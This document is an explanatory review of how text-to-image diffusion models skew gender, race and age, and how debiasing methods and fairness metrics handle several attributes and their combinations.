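# Balancing gender, race, age and other attributes together in text-to-image diffusion models

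## How diffusion models come to favour some groups, and where debiasing intervenes

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When a prompt gives an occupation or a trait but leaves the person's appearance open ("a photo of a doctor"), the model fills in a gender, a race and an age, and over many images it does so unevenly. Researchers call such a prompt "neutral" and call the properties they want to balance "attributes". A "group" is one combination of attribute values, such as "older Black woman". Debiasing methods try to change how often each value or group appears.

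### From noise to an image

Training starts from real images with captions. The developers mix random noise $\epsilon$ into an image $x_0$, a little or a lot depending on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so the image at the last step is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction of $\epsilon$. Generation reverses the noising, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image and the sampler removes a portion of it, until an image remains. Training typically uses 1,000 steps, but with a faster sampler, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) needed only about 20 to generate an image in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*.

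Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and can expand it back into an image. They then ran the diffusion on the latents, so training and sampling took much less computation.

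The same prompt produces a different person when the random starting noise changes, so a single picture of a male doctor is no evidence of bias. The skew is in the distribution of images and only appears over dozens of them.

### How the prompt shapes the picture

A pretrained text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how the encoder's output reaches the denoising network through cross-attention layers at several resolutions.

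In cross-attention each position in the image computes a query $Q$, and each text token supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer outputs

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image position compares its query with every token's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes in the tokens' values in those proportions. The weights form a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots them for "bear" and "bird" in one prompt, to show which part of the picture each word affects.

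The vector for "nurse" can encode gender as well as occupation. If the text encoder places the word nearer to "woman" than to "man", that association carries over into the image. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count this as one of two sources of bias. The other is the image network, which may favour the majority group's appearance whatever the text vectors contain.

### Two designs of the denoising network

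The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, which reduces the latent to a coarse grid and builds it up again, with cross-attention layers along the way. These layers use the text encoder's output vectors to update the features at each image position, but leave the vectors unchanged.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the multimodal diffusion transformer built for Stable Diffusion 3. The model cuts the latent into small patches, joins the patches and the text tokens into one sequence, and computes attention over the whole sequence. Text and image have separate weights, but attention lets each change the other, so the representation of "nurse" shifts from layer to layer as the picture forms. FLUX.1 starts with separate text and image streams and merges them in its later layers. Both models also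 use rectified flow, in which the network learns to follow a straight line between noise and image, though sampling still proceeds in steps.

The distinction matters because most debiasing research used the older U-Net design. Chen and colleagues point out that many methods that work inside the U-Net rely on parts the transformer lacks, such as the bottleneck at the coarsest grid or a separate cross-attention map. A good result on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

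### Classifier-free guidance

Models sampled as described so far follow their prompts rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blanked out the conditioning information (for a text model, the caption) at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and with an empty one, $\varnothing$. At each sampling step the method computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

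$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

At $s = 1$, this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Ho and Salimans write $s$ as $1 + w$. Users can set $s$, which defaults to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Larger values produce images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

The loss of variety also affects the people in the pictures. In idealised form, guidance samples from $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^s$, which raises the probability that an image fits the prompt to the power $s$. Suppose an empty prompt gives men and women equally often and "engineer" gives 80% men, a ratio of 4 to 1. If gender were the only thing that distinguished engineers from other people, a scale of 2 would make the ratio 16 to 1, or 94% men. Real models drift much less, presumably because most of what marks an engineer is in the clothes and the setting. They still drift in the same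 direction, which depends on whether the prompt yields a larger share of men than the *empty prompt* does, not on whether it yields more than half.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this effect in practice. They compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, each phrased in four ways. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance amplified the real-world majority in 96.2% of cases for occupations that are mostly male in US workforce statistics, but in only 39.6% for those that are mostly female. For Stable Diffusion 3 the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%. They trace the asymmetry to an empty prompt that leans female. Guidance pushed the images towards men below a tipping point of about 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the tipping points fell to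 52% and 50%.

A debiasing result obtained at one guidance scale may therefore not hold at another. Kim and colleagues used the method of Shen and colleagues to debias Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a scale of 7.5, then varied the scale from 2.5 to 12.5. The gap between the lowest and highest share of women still averaged 19.3 percentage points.

### Why a neutral prompt gives a skewed set of people

Guidance amplifies an existing bias, much of which comes from the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. About 42% of them looked male and 35% female, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% looked White, roughly four times the share who looked Black, the next largest group. More than half showed no clear sign of race.

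The captions also tie groups to topics. Images with crime-related words in their captions showed men 57% more often than expected from their overall share, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. Some topics are tied to a combination of attributes. "Beauty pageants" was among the topics most typical of White women, and "poverty/hunger" was among those most typical of Black women.

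Girrbach and colleagues then checked how far such patterns carry over into a model. For thousands of words like "sailor" or "client", they compared the share of women in the captioned photographs with the share in images from two early Stable Diffusion versions. A straight line through the data accounted for 63–64% of the variation between words. This is strong evidence that gender skew carries over from the data, even though these versions were trained on a larger sister collection rather than LAION-400M itself. The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words occurred often enough alongside people who were not White. Racial skew could plausibly come from the data in the same way, but nobody has shown it with this method.

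Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, separate two patterns that a plain count of faces would mix together. They call the first *ignorance*: the model defaults to the majority group everywhere, whatever the prompt is about. The second is *discrimination*: the model ties some groups to favourable words and others to unfavourable ones. (Both are labels for output statistics and imply nothing about intent.)

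Luo and colleagues distinguish ignorance from discrimination by using pairs of opposite prompts, such as "rich" and "poor", and comparing the images with real population shares. If White people are too frequent under both words, the pair counts towards ignorance. If they are too frequent under "rich" and too rare under "poor", it counts towards discrimination. The score starts at 50 and rises for discrimination or falls for ignorance, by an amount that grows with the square of the deviations. All eight models in the study scored between 62 and 66, on the side of discrimination. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that minorities are merely scarce in the data, since scarcity alone would make them rare under both words. The score measures only which bias prevails on balance, not how large either one is.

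Their illustration is the prompt "an attractive person". These are the percentages of images that showed women, White people and young people (up to 30) in five of the models:

| Model | Women | White | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.69 | 78.75 | 99.06 |
| SDXL | 69.38 | 94.69 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 83.44 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Cascade | 84.69 | 91.88 | 100 |
| Playground 2.5 | 65 | 97.5 | 100 |

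Luo and colleagues interpret this as the model associating a favourable word with one kind of person. The table alone cannot show that, because a model that draws White people for every prompt would produce a similar middle column. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the opposite prompt, which is why the prompts are paired.

The models' ranking depends on the attribute. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the least skewed on race and the most skewed on gender, while Playground 2.5 comes closest to an even gender split, but 97.5% of its pictures show White people. The figures for gender, race and age together imply that at least 62.5% of each model's pictures showed a young White woman, even if no picture differed from that group on more than one attribute. For PixArt-Σ, the minimum is 83%.

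### Where debiasing intervenes

The machinery offers three places to act.

- **The prompt or its tokens.** A method can add words such as "female" or "Asian" to the prompt, or change the vectors that represent it, before any denoising starts.
- **The denoising steps.** A method can push the half-finished image, or the network's internal state, towards a chosen attribute value while sampling runs, and leave the weights as they are.
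- **The weights.** A method can train the text encoder or the denoising network further, so that the unchanged prompt gives a different mix of people.

One of the two training devices that come up throughout this literature is the *soft token*, an extra vector that sits next to the prompt's own tokens and corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts only these vectors. Shen and colleagues put five of them in front of occupation prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the average gap between the shares of men and women in the generated images fell from 0.67 to 0.24.

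*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) changes the network itself while training relatively few numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the dimension those two matrices share. Shen and colleagues used a rank of 50, which for a 768 by 768 matrix means training 76,800 numbers instead of the 589,824 in full training.

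Nearly all of this work depends on *attribute classifiers*, separate models that label the gender, race or age of a generated face. Some methods train against a classifier's output, and almost every evaluation counts a classifier's labels. If a method uses the same classifier for both, its model can score well by producing faces that the classifier mislabels. Shen and colleagues evaluated their results with separately trained classifiers but still noticed that fine-tuning the U-Net could produce faces that a classifier labelled as one gender and a human viewer saw as the other.

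Classifier accuracy varies a great deal between attributes. Luo and colleagues had ten annotators label 1,000 generated images, then compared several models' labels with theirs. CLIP, a common choice of classifier, matched the annotators on sex in 87.2% of cases, on race in 71.4% and on age in 37.9%. Their own classifier, fine-tuned on a large set of labelled faces, reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%. If errors on the three attributes were independent, CLIP would get all three right for about 24% of the images and the fine-tuned model for about 94%. Race labels are unreliable even when people assign them. In Girrbach and colleagues' validation, two humans agreed with each other only slightly more than they did with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

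Balancing one attribute means changing one set of shares, say from 84% men to 50%. To balance gender, race and age together, the same added words, push during sampling or weight change must correct all three, even though correcting one can shift another. The combinations must be balanced too, since a set of pictures can be half women and half old people without including any old women. How does balancing several attributes differ from balancing one, and which of the three kinds of intervention works best as the number of attributes grows?

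## Balance on each attribute and balance on every combination

Whether a set of images counts as balanced depends on which shares one looks at.

### Marginal, conditional and joint balance

Let $p(g,r,a)$ be the share of images that show a person of gender $g$, race $r$ and age $a$. Over all groups, these shares form the *joint distribution*. Summing over race and age gives the *marginal distribution* of gender:

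$$p(g) = \sum_{r,a} p(g,r,a)$$

A *conditional distribution* gives the shares of one attribute within part of the set, for instance the age split among Black women only:

$$p(a \mid g,r) = \frac{p(g,r,a)}{p(g,r)}$$

A set is balanced if its shares match those of a target distribution $q$. The simplest target is equal shares, which the examples below assume. Marginal balance requires only that gender, race and age each match their own targets. Conditional balance of age, given gender and race, requires the target age split within every combination of gender and race. Joint balance requires $p(g,r,a) = q(g,r,a)$ for every combination of gender, race and age.

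Joint balance implies the other two, but conditional balance guarantees less than one might expect. If 90 of 100 images show men, ten show women and half of each are old, then age is balanced within each gender although gender is badly skewed. Reaching joint balance this way takes a chain of conditions, because

$$p(g,r,a) = p(g)\,p(r \mid g)\,p(a \mid g,r).$$

Gender has to be balanced overall, race within each gender, and age within each combination of the two.

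The prompt behaves like one more attribute. A model that draws only male doctors and only female nurses is balanced on gender across the two prompts together, but not on either prompt alone. Shen and colleagues therefore score each prompt separately and then average the scores. The difference this makes is clear in their age figures for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, where about 20% of the people across all occupations looked roughly 40 or older, but everyone generated for "senator" did.

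### Two sets of images that pass the weaker tests

Suppose half of the images show young White women and the other half show old Black men. Gender, race and age are each split 50/50, but with two values per attribute, six of the eight possible groups are absent. The conditional distributions reveal the problem, since all the women are young and all the men are old.

Shen and colleagues trained a model to draw 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race to avoid a pitfall they name, in which the model could have met the target by making the old people mostly Black men. Their main text reports age shares only overall and per occupation, so it does not show how well this worked within each combination.

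Research on classifiers already had a two-attribute version of the example. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women, in a population split evenly by race and gender. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the White people, but no Black women. They called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their experiments, standard learning methods applied to real data produced similar violations without anyone intending them. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments several common correction methods often met fairness constraints for each attribute separately but violated them for combinations. This evidence comes from classifiers,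 so it does not show how often image models fail in the same way.

Checking attributes in pairs would catch the example above, because White women make up half of the images and Black women none. A second set passes even that check. It contains four groups, each with a quarter of the images:

- young White men
- young Black women
- old White women
- old Black men

If "woman", "Black" and "old" are each coded as 1 and the other values as 0, each of the four groups has an even number of ones (even parity). Every pair of values from different attributes occurs in exactly one group. For example, there is one group of old women and one of old White people. Gender and race are therefore balanced together, as are gender and age, and race and age. But half of the eight possible groups are missing, including old Black women. In this set, gender alone doesn't predict age, but gender and race together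 determine it.

The construction works for any number of binary attributes. If only the even-parity groups appear, leaving out any one attribute makes the rest look perfectly balanced, even though half of the full combinations never occur. So even checking every smaller combination cannot prove that the full combinations are balanced.

Eight shares that add up to one have seven degrees of freedom. Fixing the three marginal distributions removes three of them, and fixing the three pairs removes three more, leaving one. With every pair balanced, the four groups listed above must each have a share of 12.5% plus some amount, and the four missing groups must each have 12.5% minus the same amount. In the second set, that amount is 12.5 percentage points, the largest possible.

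### When marginal balance is enough

Marginal balance does guarantee joint balance if the attributes are independent and the target treats them as independent too:

$$p(g,r,a) = p(g)\,p(r)\,p(a)$$

If all three attributes are mutually independent, three even splits give every group $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, or 12.5%. Pairwise independence is not enough, because every pair of attributes in the second set is independent and half the groups are still missing.

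A developer could try to make gender, race and age independent by choosing each one separately at random and adding the results to the prompt. The attributes will then be independent in the prompts, but they will be independent in the images only if the model draws every combination equally reliably. Independence is also the wrong goal if the images should match a real population in which the attributes are correlated, such as one where a larger share of women than men are old.

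Sometimes only marginal balance is possible. Four pictures cannot show all eight groups, but the four even-parity groups would be an excellent choice for that batch because they balance every attribute and every pair of attributes. This becomes a problem only if the next batch contains the same four groups. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* that researchers who study committee selection also aim for the right shares on each attribute separately. For image search, they wanted the right shares on combinations as well.

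### The pairwise score and its ceiling

Shen and colleagues score a prompt by comparing every group with every other group. If there are $K$ groups and $\text{freq}(i)$ is the share of group $i$, then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{i<j} |\text{freq}(i) - \text{freq}(j)|.$$

This is the average gap between two groups' shares, and it is zero when all shares are equal. The worst case is a set in which everyone belongs to one group. That group differs by 1 from each of the other $K-1$, and those do not differ from one another, so the sum is $K-1$ and the score is

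$$\frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2}{K}.$$

No other set can score higher. Any distribution is a mixture of $K$ one-group distributions, and because the score is convex, the mixture's score cannot exceed the highest score among those distributions.

The ceiling therefore falls as the number of groups rises. It is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for the four race categories that Shen and colleagues use, and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.67 on gender, 0.42 on race and 0.21 on the combinations. These scores are 67%, 84% and 84% of their ceilings, so the low score on the combinations does not mean that the model is least biased there. A joint score of 0.21 is close to the worst possible. The model would get that score if one group filled 86% of the images and the other seven had 2% each.

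The first worked case has two groups at 50% and six at zero. Twelve of the 28 pairs differ by 0.5 and the rest are equal, so the score is 6/28, or 0.214. This set is evenly split on gender, race and age taken separately, yet it scores about the same on its eight groups as the unmodified model does on its own eight.

How large an improvement is also depends on the number of groups. A drop of 0.1 is a tenth of the possible range for gender, but two-fifths of the possible range for eight groups.

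### A score with a fixed range

Chen and colleagues use a score that runs from 0 to 1 however many groups there are. With $p_i$ for the share of group $i$ and $k$ for the number of groups, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |p_i - 1/k|}{2(1 - 1/k)}.$$

Half of the sum in the numerator is the total variation distance, which is the share of images that would have to switch groups to make all groups the same size. It is largest, at $1 - 1/k$, when all images show one group. $F$ is therefore 1 when the groups are the same size and 0 when all images show one group. In the first worked case, 75% of the images would have to switch and the maximum is 87.5%, so $F$ is $1 - 0.75/0.875 \approx 0.14$.

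With only two groups, $F$ is 1 minus the pairwise score. Unmodified FLUX.1-dev had an $F$ of 0.084 on gender, which corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, and 0.135 on gender and race combined. These two values of $F$ can be compared directly.

With more groups, the pairwise score can distinguish sets that have the same $F$. If four groups have shares of 50%, 25%, 25% and zero, a quarter of the images would have to switch groups to reach balance, so $F$ is 0.67. If the first group keeps its 50% and the other three have a sixth each, no group is missing, but a quarter of the images would still have to switch, so $F$ is again 0.67. The pairwise score is 0.25 for the first set and 0.17 for the second.

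A joint score is informative only alongside the marginal scores, because neither the pairwise score nor $F$ shows which groups are missing or how each attribute is distributed. Suppose old White men fill 87.5% of a set, and the other seven groups share the remainder equally. The pairwise score is 0.214 and $F$ is 0.14, the same as in the first worked case, but this set is about 93% male, while the other was half male.

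Both formulas also use equal shares as the target. A model that is told to draw 75% young and 25% old people and produces exactly that split would get 0.5 on either score.

### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Oesterling and colleagues designed a measure that allows other targets and other sets of groups. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted it to image generation. For a prompt that yields images with distribution $G$, and a reference distribution $R$ that serves as the target, the definition is

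$$\text{MPR}(\mathcal C, G, R) = \sup_{c \in \mathcal C} \big|\,\mathbb E_G[c(X)] - \mathbb E_R[c(X)]\,\big|.$$

Each function $c$ assigns a number to an image, for example 1 if it shows an old woman and −1 if not. The two expectations are the averages of that number over the generated images and over the reference. MPR is the largest gap between these averages that any function in the family $\mathcal C$ can produce. (The supremum, sup, is the maximum or, if there is none, the limit that the gaps approach.) The reference can be a balanced collection of faces, census figures or a set of photographs suited to the prompt.

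The choice of family determines which combinations count. Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees. A tree of depth 2 splits the images into four cells by two yes-or-no attributes, such as "woman" and "old", and assigns 1 or −1 to each cell. The gap is largest when every cell with too many images gets 1 and every cell with too few gets −1. It then equals the sum of the cells' absolute deviations from the reference, which is twice the total variation distance. For trees of depth $\ell$, MPR is the largest such sum over all choices of $\ell$ attributes.

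Depth 1 therefore tests marginal balance, depth 2 tests pairs and depth 3 tests triples. With equal shares as the reference and three binary attributes, the measures come out as follows:

| Set of images | Pairwise score | F | MPR, depth 1 | MPR, depth 2 | MPR, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight groups equally | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four even-parity groups | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
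| Young White women and old Black men | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One group only | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Stopping at a small depth saves a lot of work. Ten binary attributes make 1,024 groups, most of which would need very large samples to measure. At depth 2 there are 45 pairs with four cells each, which makes 180 shares, and a typical cell holds a quarter of the images. But as the second row shows, a family that stops at pairs can give a perfect result to a set with half the groups missing.

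Some limit on which subgroups to consider is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it misclassifies. If an auditor may define groups after seeing the results, every imperfect system fails, so the set of groups has to be fixed beforehand and kept reasonably simple.

However, some families of functions are too simple to detect imbalances across combinations. Jung and colleagues also suggest linear functions, which multiply each attribute by a weight and add up the results. When the inputs are plain attribute labels, the average of this sum depends only on the average of each label, that is, on the marginal distributions. Linear MPR is therefore zero in both worked cases. It can reflect combinations only if the inputs already encode them, as richer image features might.

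Jung and colleagues used the trees to measure how several models respond to loaded words, with a face collection balanced for gender, age and race as the reference. For "thug", Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.81 at depth 1, where the question was whether the person looked Black, and 0.84 at depth 3, so one attribute accounted for nearly all of the imbalance. For "terrorist", SDXL scored 0.47 at depth 1 and 0.79 at depth 3, and the three questions were whether the person looked male, Indian and Middle Eastern.

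Attributes that are skewed independently can also produce a rise like that, so it doesn't prove that the bias lies in the combinations. If 90% of images show men and 90% show White people, with no link between the two, MPR is 0.8 at depth 1 and 1.12 at depth 2. Also, two of the three questions in the "terrorist" example are about race. The trees still have an advantage over a score alone, because their questions show which attributes are involved.

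MPR values are hard to compare across experiments. Using 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1 halves every result, and Jung and colleagues' tables do not seem to use the same scale. In a comparison of debiasing methods, their unmodified model averages 1.18 on gender alone, but the tree formula cannot give much more than 1 for two evenly split values.

All three measures also depend on the categories. Shen and colleagues merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people into one class because their classifiers could not reliably distinguish some race categories. A set of images could therefore be perfectly balanced over their eight groups and contain no Latinas. Jung and colleagues kept seven race categories, and their race classifier was right 77% of the time, compared with 98% for gender.

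### Intersectionality and what counting leaves out

The demand to look at combinations of attributes is older than text-to-image models. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression overlap and shape particular people's experience. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off workers by seniority, so the Black women it had hired since then were the first to go. The court would consider sex discrimination or race discrimination but not a claim that combined them, so in effect it checked only the marginal distributions. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired White women in the earlier years.

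*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure et al., 2025) distinguishes two readings of intersectionality. On the additive reading, disadvantages accumulate, so a Black woman bears the burden of racism plus the burden of sexism. On the interactive reading, racism and sexism together produce effects that the sum of their separate effects doesn't predict, such as a stereotype that applies to Black women but not to Black men or White women.

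Shukla and colleagues place most research on subgroups, including that of Kearns and colleagues, nearer to the additive reading. They place their own work nearer to the interactive one, because they change one attribute and measure what happens to the others. The first placement is doubtful, because a joint count measures the share of Black women directly rather than inferring it from the shares of women and of Black people. In the even-parity set, every attribute and every pair of attributes is balanced, so the entire imbalance is an interaction. A count of all eight groups finds that interaction but cannot explain where it came from.

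A more basic objection is that a model could balance every combination of attributes perfectly without addressing what concerned Crenshaw. She wrote about oppression, meaning what courts, employers and social movements do to people in a certain position. A table of groups replaces this with combinations of visible traits and weights them all equally, so a shortage of young White men counts as much as a shortage of old Black women, whatever their histories. The table also gives no reason to stop at any particular set of attributes. Groups can be split endlessly by class, disability or religion, and stopping at any point leaves the groups defined by the remaining attributes uncounted.

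The reply to this criticism is that joint counts test for one symptom of oppression and were never meant as a theory of it. The symptom is the absence of a group that seems present when each attribute is checked separately. The General Motors case centred on such an absence, and a joint count of the company's employees would have made it hard to overlook. The reply seems right but limited. It justifies joint counts as a necessary check, but it does not answer the critics' other point, because the choice of attributes and target is a judgement about who has been wronged and cannot be derived from the formula.

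Equal counts also don't ensure that every group is portrayed with equal dignity. A set could contain the right number of old Black women and show all of them as frail or servile. Shukla and colleagues included clothing, emotion, body type and surroundings among their attributes, and found that librarians generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked happier in informal clothes. Treating such features as further attributes makes part of the problem countable, but creates many more groups to balance.

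Disability shows the limits of balancing attributes. Earlier work found that image models asked for "a person with a disability" mostly draw wheelchair users. Jung and colleagues followed this up by comparing three models' images with US health statistics on disability and race, and found too many wheelchair users and a racial skew among them. Balancing gender, race and age in these images would still leave most of them showing wheelchair users. Matching the statistics on disability itself would be harder, because many cognitive and hearing impairments have no visible sign, and a model could make them countable only by adding a stereotyped sign.

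## How the number of groups grows, and what distribution to aim for

Every added attribute multiplies the number of groups by its number of values. Two genders, four races and three ages make 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 groups. Adding three body types and two disability values brings the total to 24 × 3 × 2 = 144. Balancing only the marginal distributions involves far fewer proportions, because the values of each attribute are added instead of multiplied, giving 2 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 14 for the same five attributes.

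Shukla and colleagues studied eight attributes with two to six values each, which combine to make 6,912 groups. They looked at the distribution of one attribute at a time, so they didn't need images for every group. Jung and colleagues mention a set of 27 attributes that makes over 7 billion groups, and measuring those would take billions of images.

### What a small sample can show

Studies generate rather few images per prompt. Luo and colleagues used eight, *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used 12, Shukla and colleagues used 48, and Shen and colleagues used 60 to 160.

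Suppose a model is perfectly balanced over $K$ groups, so that each new image is equally likely to show any of them. The probability that $n$ images all miss one particular group is $(1-1/K)^n$, and the expected number of missing groups is

$$K\left(1-\frac1K\right)^n.$$

If each image is equally likely to fall in any of 24 groups, a set of 48 images will leave about 3.1 groups empty on average, so finding three empty groups is no evidence against the model. With 144 groups, 48 images can fill at most 48 groups, which leaves at least 96 empty. The expected number is 103, because some images repeat a group.

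Chance also affects the scores. The pairwise score, which averages the gaps between groups' shares, is zero for a perfectly balanced distribution but almost never for a sample from it. Take the gap between two groups' observed shares. Each image raises it by $1/n$ with probability $1/K$, lowers it by $1/n$ with the same probability, and otherwise leaves it alone. Over $n$ images the gap therefore has mean zero and variance $2/(Kn)$. A normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected score of a perfect model is roughly

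$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{Kn}}.$$

Shen and colleagues used 60 images for two genders, 80 for four races and 160 for the eight combinations. With these sample sizes, even a perfect model would score about 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03 by chance. After joint debiasing, their model scored 0.16, 0.09 and 0.06. The remaining bias is clearly smaller than these scores suggest, but subtracting the perfect model's scores wouldn't measure it, because real imbalance and chance don't simply add. Averaging over 50 test occupations doesn't remove the effect of chance. The score can't go below zero, so the average becomes steadier without moving towards zero.

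The chance scores shrink as groups are added, but the worst possible score, $2/K$, shrinks faster. As a fraction of the worst score, chance contributes about $\sqrt{K/(\pi n)}$. At 48 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would give the following results (calculated exactly, since the approximation is poor for 144 groups):

| Groups | Expected missing groups | Chance score | Chance score as share of worst score | Average images needed to see every group |
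|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 11% | 3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 23% | 22 |
| 24 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 39% | 91 |
| 144 | 103 | 0.01 | 76% | 799 |

The score $F$, which runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for perfect balance, has the same problem in reverse. Fu and colleagues use it with 12 images per prompt. If each prompt is scored separately, a model that draws every group with equal probability would average about 0.77 for two genders, 0.70 for their five race labels and 0.62 for the ten combinations. A method could therefore be as balanced as random sampling allows and still appear to need much improvement.

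*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring this kind of error leads people to mistake random fluctuation for bias and to overlook small but real differences in large groups. It proposes a statistical test suited to the group's size. It also warns against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, when samples are very small. For example, an empty group stays empty in every resample, so its share appears to be exactly zero with no uncertainty.

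Shukla and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the number of images. Dropping 8 of the 48 images changed their estimates of how one attribute affects another by 10.5%, and dropping 32 changed them by 31.3%. They take this as a sign that the estimates are robust to moderate reductions. But the 48-image estimates used as the baseline also contain chance error, and the test covered attributes with at most six values, not 24 or 144 groups.

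Users see even less, because many image tools return only four pictures at a time. With a model balanced over 24 groups, the four pictures show four different groups 77% of the time, compared with 57% for a model that can draw only 12 of those groups. A user could not tell the two models apart from one request, or from several.

All of this assumes that each image is an independent draw. A system that counts the images it has generated for each group can balance them more evenly by choosing the group that is furthest behind. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes such a system, which produced five or six images for each of nine race labels in a set of 50. Independent draws would rarely be so even. But counting only works within a batch or a stored history, and with 144 groups the batch has to be large before the counts can even out.

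### Equal shares, statistics and user-set targets

Equal shares are the most common target. They need no data, apply to any prompt, and don't carry a profession's past exclusion of women or minorities into new pictures. But they can give odd results. With three age bands of up to 30, 31 to 60, and over 60, a third of generated firefighters would be over 60. Shen and colleagues avoided this by targeting 75% young and 25% old people.

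The main alternative is to match real-world demographics. Luo and colleagues use global population data for general prompts such as "an attractive person" and US labour statistics for occupations. They chose the US figures because they are complete and fit the occupational classification behind the prompts. They also cite evidence that gender and age within occupations are broadly similar across developed economies. That evidence doesn't cover race, and the racial makeup of the US workforce is a poor guide to that of most other countries. Luo and colleagues call the figures "practical proxies" and concede that they may miss regional and cultural variation.

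Mixing two sources also means that the target for race changes between "a kind person" and "a kind teacher", though nothing in the prompts justifies the change. The first target is based on the world and the second on the United States.

A deeper objection to any statistical target is that it can reproduce past discrimination, even when the data are good. If few women work as engineers because employers kept them out, a model that matches the statistics will keep showing few women as engineers. Defenders can reply that the model at least adds no bias of its own, and that the target can be checked. Real-world statistics are a good standard for detecting *amplification*, where a model exaggerates a real imbalance, but a weaker guide to what a picture of an engineer in a school book should look like.

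The third option is to let users decide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets the user pick a kind of target, such as equal shares, US statistics, or global statistics. A language model looks up the figures and returns them with sources and a confidence score. No statistics exist for the prompt "a happy person", so the model must return a confidence of zero, and the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types. The system then divides a fixed number of images among the groups in proportion to the target.

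Their example for "doctor" has 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". A model can't draw someone who is "Other", and the small shares are hard to divide further. In a set of 48 images, 5.8% is about 2.8 images of Black doctors, which is less than half an image for each combination of two genders and three ages.

The advantage of this approach is that the target is on record, so anyone can dispute it. Nizam and Davis are explicit that it doesn't stop a user from choosing a biased one. *DebiasPI* shows how literally such a system can take its instructions. Asked for 90% White faces and an even split of the rest among eight other labels, it produced 40 White faces out of 50. (That is 80%, although the paper describes the target as met exactly.)

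Users may also care about some attributes more than others. InterMit, the correction method of Shukla and colleagues, lets them set a target and an importance weight for each attribute. The weights add up to one, and the method stops when the weighted average distance from the targets falls below 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the method can stop while one attribute is still far from its target. With two equally weighted attributes, it would stop at a distance of zero on one and just under 0.70 on the other.

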